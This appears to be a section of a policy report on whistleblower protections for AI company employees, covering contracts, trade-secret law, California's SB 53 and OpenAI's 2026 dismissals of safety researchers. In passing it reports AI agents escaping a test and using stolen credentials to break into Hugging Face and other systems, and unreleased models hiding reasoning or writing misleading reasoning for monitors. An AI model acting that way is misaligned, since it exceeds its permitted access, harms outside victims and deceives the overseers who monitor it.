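| Consent | The person must agree, though sometimes under financial pressure | The law applies without consent; staff with security clearances also sign an agreement |
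| Main penalty | Money: damages, lost equity or a fixed sum for each breach | Prison |
| Who enforces it | The company, through a court or a private arbitrator | Government prosecutors |
| Opinions and public facts | A non-disparagement agreement covers both | Classification covers secret information, not opinions |

Contracts can be stricter than secrecy law because they can prohibit criticism that reveals no secrets. A retired official may call a classified program reckless as long as she reveals nothing secret about it, but OpenAI's agreement would have prohibited a former employee from calling the company reckless even on the basis of a newspaper article. The contrast is not perfect, because governments use contracts too. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted for review.

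Contracts are weaker in most other respects. A company's contract does not bind a supplier's electrician who never signed it, although the supplier may have its own. To enforce a contract, the company must sue, which draws attention to the accusation and may force the company to hand over internal documents. OpenAI dropped its clauses within a week because of public embarrassment alone. Lawmakers can also override contracts, as California did with SB 53, which bars large AI developers from using them to gag certain staff. A government running a secret project has much less reason to weaken its own secrecy laws.

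### Federal limits on gagging contracts

American labour law restricts what employers can put in severance agreements. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay or working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the board that enforces the act ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement whose broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms require employees to give up this right. A federal appeals court upheld the outcome in 2024 without endorsing all the board's reasoning, and a later board could reverse the rule.

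This protection is poorly suited to enforcing a pause. A group of engineers who objected to dangerous working conditions would have a good claim, but one engineer who reported a forbidden training run might not be acting with colleagues or complaining about her own job. The act also excludes managers and supervisors, who are among the most likely to know about a breach.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 helps more directly. It gives immunity from federal and state trade-secret law to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed with a court under seal. Contractors and consultants qualify as well as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees when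 they sue an employee whose agreement omits it. According to Whistleblower Network News, the lawyers in the SEC case listed this act among the laws that OpenAI's agreements might have violated.

The immunity would best protect employees who report violations of a pause if the pause were law. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise to pause may not have broken any law, so an employee who passed its secrets to an official might have no immunity. The statute also refers only to trade-secret law, which leaves open whether the company could sue for breach of contract. Congress could fix both problems by making the pause legally binding and protecting reports about it from every kind of lawsuit.

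### What trade-secret law still punishes

The immunity does not cover an insider who goes to a newspaper. The company can seek a court order to stop further disclosure, and damages that a judge may triple if the insider acted wilfully and maliciously. Information counts as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A company would struggle to show that the bare fact of a forbidden training run met this definition. Training logs and code are much more likely to qualify, and they are also the evidence that would make a report believable.

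Even employees of private companies can go to prison for some disclosures. Stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years if the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner financially and knows that the theft will harm the owner. The maximum rises to 15 years if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both crimes for taking confidential files about the company's AI systems. Ding was not a whistleblower, and prosecutors would find it harder to convict someone who wasn't seeking personal gain.

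Insiders can also be prosecuted for how they obtain evidence. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The immunity for confidential reports would not protect someone who used such methods, whatever the motive, because Congress kept the laws against obtaining material by unlawful access.

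The immunity covers disclosures to American officials but not to a foreign government or a treaty's inspectors, which is its most important gap for an international pause. An engineer in California who sent training logs directly to foreign inspectors could face a lawsuit. She could also be charged with economic espionage if prosecutors argued that she meant to benefit another state. It would be safer for her to tell an American agency in confidence and hope that it informed the inspectors.

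## What have AI companies promised employees who want to warn?

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for broader promises. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called on companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money that a person has already earned.
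2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns about risks to the public as well as to those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

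Eleven of the signers, including Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signers argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share that knowledge. They said employees are therefore among the few people who can hold a company to account, but broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They expected little help from ordinary whistleblower law because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were legal.

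In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned a government body.

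A voluntary pause would leave the same gap, and the fourth principle would matter most because under the third, an engineer could say publicly that her employer was breaking its pause but might not be allowed to publish the training logs that would prove it.

### What companies have accepted

Companies had the least trouble with the first principle. OpenAI had already started releasing people from their non-disparagement agreements. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote promises about such clauses into its Responsible Scaling Policy.

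Both companies also adopted part of the second principle. OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous integrity hotline. In October 2024 it published a Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation against staff who report in good faith and recognises their right to go to government agencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month promised staff an anonymous way to report possible violations of the policy to the executive in charge of it, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised to protect those who reported and to let them go to the board if their report concerned that officer.

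Anthropic's channel is close to what a pause would need. The 2024 policy set conditions under which the company would stop training a model, so a report that Anthropic had broken the policy could also be a report that it had defected from a pause. But both companies' channels send reports to the company itself, whereas the letter asked for one that also reached regulators and independent experts. If the company's leaders had ordered the breach, they might read the reports about it. Anonymity also offers less protection on a small project, where the details in a report may identify its author among 20 people.

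Other developers have made fewer promises specific to AI. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against people who report misconduct. xAI stated in its August 2025 risk management framework that its employees have whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The threat from a forbidden training run that was months from completion might not count as imminent. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to give certain staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, so this part of the second principle is no longer voluntary for them.

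The OpenAI and Anthropic policies of 2024 do not include the fourth principle. Companies have an understandable reason to resist it, since the employee would decide whether the other channels had failed, and rivals and foreign governments could read whatever she published. But without it, an employee who has tried every official channel without success still risks her job if she takes proof to the press.

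### A dismissal in January 2026

OpenAI's promise not to retaliate came into question in January 2026, when it dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected in the previous few weeks to the risky planned launch of an "adult mode" and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

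The timing is consistent with retaliation, but someone who raises a valid concern can also commit misconduct. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without evidence that OpenAI largely controls, such as complaints, emails and the managers' reasons. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger legal protection, point out that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like hers was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will notice this. A promise not to retaliate is therefore hard to enforce even when it is in writing.

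### The dismissals of autumn 2026

A second set of dismissals at OpenAI concerned contact with outside safety experts. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea".

On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signing for his company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. One of the four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed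 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding".

Two days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff:

- Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact in the Hugging Face investigation.
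- Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. He was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable", which means that people can spot dangerous plans by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.
- Jasmine Wang was a program manager who had helped lead the team that prepares formal arguments that a model is safe.

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR. On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

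The three said they had heard quite different reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that OpenAI was inventing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time. They say Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

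Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not, so the executive's messages appeared alongside her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking information to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model was causing security concerns. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit models that people can't monitor. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They urged OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, ensure people can still monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

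According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to him, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

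The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and they also erase records that might have cleared the researchers. Balesni says he shared edited documents with outsiders, so the dispute may partly be about whether those documents still contained confidential information. OpenAI has not said publicly which information the three mishandled.

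Commentators disagree about how the dismissals fit with the accord. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. All three help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they are not neutral. OpenAI could reply that a promise to work with an auditor does not let each employee decide what to send to outside experts. That reply would be stronger if the company had published clear rules on what staff may share.

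The three deny leaking and do not claim to have exposed wrongdoing, so it is doubtful that they were whistleblowers. Their case still matters for a pause because Balesni was working on a kind of pause, a limit that several companies would adopt together. Companies could hardly agree on such a limit, or let auditors check it, unless their employees were free to talk to people outside.

A similar dispute had occurred at OpenAI two years earlier. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI accused of leaking in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI had reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

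### The effect on colleagues

Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal made people they had worked with afraid to speak. They had an interest in saying so, but even a modest effect could matter. Suppose the dismissals halved each person's chance of speaking. In a secret one-year project with 287 people, if each person had started with a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of at least one disclosure would fall from 94% to 76%. If each had started with a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would fall from 25% to 13%.

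The halving is only an assumption, and harsh treatment can also backfire. The three researchers published their letter, colleagues argued about it inside OpenAI, and some members of Congress took an interest. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

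### General warnings

Many AI employees have warned about danger in general terms, and some have done so under their own names. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Jacob Coxon, who had explained on X why he left Anthropic, told a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 that "Companies are being extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). He also testified that leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that their developers never gave them.

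The press called Coxon a whistleblower, and he was one in the sense that he warned lawmakers about a danger. But his central claim was about the state of the technology. Lawmakers could check it against published research, and it did not identify a particular building or training run for inspectors to examine.

Anonymous employees have gone somewhat further. In November 2026, more than two dozen people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They said some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models internal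 or stop training new ones altogether, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

In response to these concerns, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

These reports would help a regulator decide which companies to inspect. They also show that many insiders will talk to a journalist if they can stay anonymous. But neither company had hidden the existence of its stronger models, since both had announced mathematical results obtained with them. The fears Mills describes are about models the companies were allowed to build, so they do not show how many of the same people would expose a forbidden one.

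The best example of a more specific disclosure in 2026 is *The Information*'s article about Astra. Somebody appears to have told its reporters about a technical method that OpenAI had not made public. Information of this kind could reveal a breach of a limit on research. The source remains unknown, and the article may not have been entirely accurate, since the researchers' letter refers to "supposed" new designs.

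Insiders at technology companies have sometimes produced much stronger evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compares the 2024 letter with the disclosures of Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee who in 2021 gave reporters and the SEC thousands of pages of internal documents about harms from the company's products. No disclosure from a leading AI developer has yet matched hers in scale.

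### Who revealed the agent incidents?

OpenAI's agent incidents are a better test than general warnings because they were specific events that some employees knew about before the public did. Casar's letter, citing *The New York Times*, says that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

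The public learned of the warnings only after the break-in. In late October OpenAI reported that it had replayed the episode with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the employees' view that better monitoring was possible, although a replay is easier than catching an attack as it happens.

Accounts differ on who first revealed the break-in, though neither credits an employee. ABC News credits OpenAI with revealing it in July, but Turner, Scorah and Koch write that OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had announced a breach. Both accounts could be true if Hugging Face reported the intrusion and OpenAI then identified its own agents as the cause.

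Outsiders also exposed at least one other incident, apparently the hijacking of a German-language wiki. According to Koch and his co-authors, OpenAI kept it quiet for weeks until external investigators found it. The business technology magazine Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September.

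OpenAI itself had published descriptions of 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No employee appears to have been the first to disclose any of the incidents publicly, though someone may have secretly helped a reporter or an investigator.

This record is discouraging for a plan that relies on insiders to expose defection. Employees saw a weakness and reported it internally, but the public learned about the consequences from the victim, outside investigators and the company. The victims had evidence because the agents had broken into their computers. Outsiders would lack such evidence of a covert training project, which can run on a company's own chips without touching anyone else's systems.

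Past cases can't show how often employees would expose a company that broke a promise to pause, because companies have rarely made such promises. Employees who helped build a powerful model that was permitted had no breach to report. A clear promise might make people more willing to speak, since they could point to a specific violation without having to argue about how dangerous the technology was.

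Events at OpenAI could test these promises. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October. The lawmakers asked it to keep the pause in place until independent oversight exists. If OpenAI secretly resumed the work in data centres it already used, the people most likely to know would be its researchers and the staff who run its clusters. They would have to decide whether to speak after seeing OpenAI dismiss three colleagues without publicly explaining what information the three had mishandled.

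## What does California's SB 53 protect?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some AI company employees who report dangers or violations. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, comply with them and report serious incidents. It also bars developers from forbidding such reports by these employees or punishing them for speaking up.

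SB 53 does not prohibit training an AI model, however powerful. When an employee reports that their company has broken a pause on AI development, SB 53 therefore protects them only if the company has also broken a law or the secret work is extremely dangerous.

### Which companies it covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework and comply with it.

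California does not appear to publish a list of these companies, and SB 53 does not make developers reveal how much computing power they have used. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, identified OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and OpenAI as the only publicly known large one.

The list is probably longer now. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue would count towards the $500 million. Anthropic, Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test, and their strongest models of 2026 have very likely passed 10^26 operations. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, calls all five "Frontier AI Companies", but no court has ruled on that label.

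The definitions may also change. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies the law covers as still for California to decide. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and aim for criteria that outsiders can check.

### Two levels of protection

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a violation of a statute or regulation. They need only have reasonable cause to believe that the violation occurred, so they remain protected if they make an honest and reasonable mistake. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation.

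SB 53 made this older law more useful by imposing new duties on developers. Any employee of a large frontier developer can now report that the company has broken its own framework, lied about following it, or failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident.

Sections 1107 to 1107.2, which SB 53 added to the Labor Code, also protect covered employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

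A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
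- by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

It is unclear exactly who belongs to the covered group. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be a critical safety incident if it causes damage. LawAI therefore suggests that the group might include anyone who works on information security. A narrower reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, an engineer who runs training jobs can't be sure whether she is covered.

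The two levels differ in other ways too. Covered employees have both kinds of protection.

| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employee (sections 1107 to 1107.2) |
|---|---|---|
| What she may report | A violation of law, including of SB 53 | A violation of SB 53, or a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
| Whom she may tell outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an investigation or hearing | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
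| Whom she may tell inside it | Someone with authority over her, or an employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| What the employer may not do | Have a rule or policy that prevents the report, or retaliate | Have a rule, policy or contract that prevents the report, or retaliate |
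| Trade secrets | The employer may still act against staff who breach trade-secret confidentiality | No such exception |

SB 53 does not define "federal authority." Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the term may not include a member of Congress.

The trade secret exception could matter in a case about a pause because it may cover training logs, and the federal immunity for confidential reports does not mention dismissal. An employee who isn't covered might be safer describing the breach to the Attorney General and letting him demand the logs.

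### The anonymous channel and the right to sue

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. Each month, the developer must update the employee who made the report on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee reported that the chief executive had ordered a secret training run, the rest of the board would learn of the accusation. The voluntary channels of 2024 mostly lacked this safeguard.

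LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who wrote many of these anonymous reports, and SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit them from trying. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired her.

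An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's actions would frighten other covered employees.

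The California Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for retaliation that violates section 1102.5, which is at most 0.002% of a large developer's revenue. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, particularly if the employee lost unvested shares worth millions. LawAI expects employees who win to receive damages, but Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify damages or back pay and still allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration.

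### How the law would apply to a broken pause

Suppose a large frontier developer has promised to stop training more capable models but secretly continues. An insider's protection under SB 53 depends on where the company made its promise, what her job is and whom she tells.

| Disclosure | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the Attorney General that the company has broken a pause in its published framework | Protected | Protected | Probably not protected |
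| Tells the Attorney General that the company has broken a private promise to rivals | Protected if she reasonably believes that the work poses a catastrophic danger | Not protected unless the company has also broken a law | Probably not protected |
| Tells a journalist or an outside evaluator about either breach | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, writing a pause into that framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A secret run that broke the pause would violate SB 53, even though it would have been legal without the promise. A researcher, an accountant and the person who allocates the chips could all report it if they were employees. If the company also publicly claimed to be keeping the pause, it would probably be breaking the ban on materially false statements about its framework.

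A pause commitment worded as "we expect to pause" might not bind the company. A company can also drop its pause, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If it changed the framework internally and began training the next day, it might have a defence against an employee who reported the run that month. It is less clear that SB 53 would enforce a pause on smaller runs of, say, 10^24 operations, because frameworks apply to frontier models.

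Even a clear violation might not cost the company much, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under the inspection rule that Parshall uses, a single penalty of that size would deter a company that valued a secret model at $1 billion only if the company put the chance of discovery above 99.9%. Damage to its reputation or a court order to stop would probably deter it more.

Breaking a private promise to a rival company does not normally violate a statute or regulation, so section 1102.5 would not protect an ordinary engineer who reported it. She would have protection if the company had also broken a law, for example by misleading investors or making false public statements about how it managed catastrophic risk.

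A covered employee could report the secret run as a danger even before the company released the model, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes development. A researcher would have a strong case if her tests showed that a half-trained model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a weak one if she knew only that the run was large and secret. Companies that wanted to make a mutual promise credible could easily fix this by each writing that promise into their published frameworks, which would give all their employees the right to report a breach.

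Neither law protects an employee who discloses information to the press or to a private safety organisation, such as an outside evaluator, even if she is right and the danger is imminent. If she had already reported to the Attorney General, that report would still be protected, but the company could argue that it dismissed her for the later disclosure. Luskin notes that California courts also allow claims for wrongful discharge when a dismissal offends public policy. Such a claim might help some employees, but it is much less certain than a statutory right.

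Outside evaluators have even less protection, because they do not work for the developer. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut protections for evaluation organisations at the last minute. A non-disclosure agreement could therefore stop an evaluator who found evidence of a forbidden run from telling a regulator, unless another law overrode the agreement.

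### Why the protected group is so small

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every kind of employee. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed this group, according to the news outlet SF Public Press, which adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. LawAI thinks some full-time, long-term contractors could persuade a court that they are employees. That argument is unlikely to help an electrician who works for a supplier and spends one day at a hidden data centre.

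Protection could make detection much more likely if it makes people more willing to speak. Suppose that 287 employees know about a breach, and that protection raises each person's yearly chance of revealing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Protecting all of them would raise the chance of at least one disclosure that year from 25% to 94%, while protecting only 30 would raise it to 43%. The tenfold increase is purely an assumption, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that stronger legal protection led employees to expose more corporate fraud. But if protection does work, much of the potential benefit is lost by covering so few people.

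Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrow wording to SF Public Press. He said that if too many people could claim protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies wanted to keep their trade secrets. This is a reasonable concern about public disclosures, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors from a law that protects only confidential reports to officials and managers, especially since SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

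Critics also object to the threshold. LawAI points out that a covered employee who foresaw 49 deaths would apparently have no right to report the danger if the company had broken no law. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not qualify either. An employee must judge in advance whether a danger meets the threshold, even though experts themselves find the technology's effects hard to predict, and she may keep quiet because she is unsure.

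Any employee can report a violation of SB 53 before anyone is hurt, and a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk needs only reasonable cause to believe in it, which is much less than proof. SF Public Press therefore goes too far when it describes employees as unprotected until harm has occurred, apart from those who predict a catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about unsafe practices that broke no law. SF Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, railways and motor vehicles had done so for years, and that they also covered contractors.

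### What officials can do with a report

Only the California Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million. He can also pass an employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters, collects companies' reports of critical safety incidents. Companies also send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house.

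LawAI doubts that these powers are enough. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. If a dangerous training run broke only a private promise, a covered employee could report it and keep her job, but the run could continue.

Insiders seem to share these doubts. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch hope that SB 53 will force California to build expertise, and they report that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. They suggest that the Office of Emergency Services could demand more detailed risk assessments. But SB 53 doesn't expressly let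 that office decide what the assessments contain, so a company might challenge such a demand.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, presumably because nobody died or was injured and the damage was well under $1 billion. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would give employees more violations to report while a model was still secret, though it would not forbid secret training.

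The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has used other powers in the meantime. He announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and sued the company in mid-November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a similar case. A court could then order the company to stop, which partly answers the criticism that officials are powerless.

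The lawsuit also shows why investigators need insiders. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this allegation is true, a company under formal investigation can still withhold a great deal for months. Section 1102.5 would generally protect an employee who gave the investigators evidence of a violation, subject to the exception for trade secrets.

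As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 or a retaliation lawsuit under its whistleblower sections, though employees may have made confidential reports. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature an annual anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that he has reviewed. This should provide the first evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

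### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang in autumn 2026. All three worked on safety, so they could argue they were covered employees. But the dispute appears to centre on information shared with outside safety groups, which are not among the permitted recipients. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes the three probably would not qualify for protection. She quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protected such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

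The researchers' statements inside OpenAI might help them more. If Balesni used his talks with board members and executives to warn of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the company's framework, and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. But none of the three appears to have said publicly that they made such a report. They say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*), and SB 53 does not protect outspokenness in general.

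The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in might have a better claim if the company ever punished them for it, because they took a specific concern to people in charge. They would still need to show that the poor monitoring violated the published framework, or that they were covered employees and reasonably feared a catastrophe. Even then, SB 53 would have protected their jobs but would not have required the executives to fix the monitoring unless the framework had promised it.

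## Which other laws protect AI company employees?

AI company employees who work outside California, or whom SB 53 does not cover, must rely on federal law or the laws of other states or countries. These laws differ most in whether they protect someone who reports a danger when no law has been broken, as may be the case when an employee reveals that her company has broken a voluntary pause.

### The federal patchwork

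The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has added protections one industry or one type of wrongdoing at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* lists these laws, each of which has its own protected group and procedure. Nuclear workers and airline staff each have their own statute, but AI workers do not.

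Financial law is the most useful substitute. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of SEC rules. An engineer at Google could use it if Google had told investors that it was keeping a pause and then secretly broken it, but probably not if Google had made the promise only to its rivals.

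Federal law protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when government employees make them. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public but leaves out the private sector. A civil servant who studied an unclassified AI model could therefore have more protection for warning about it than the company engineer who built it.

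### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill from Senator Charles Grassley, would extend a similar standard to private companies. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
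- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

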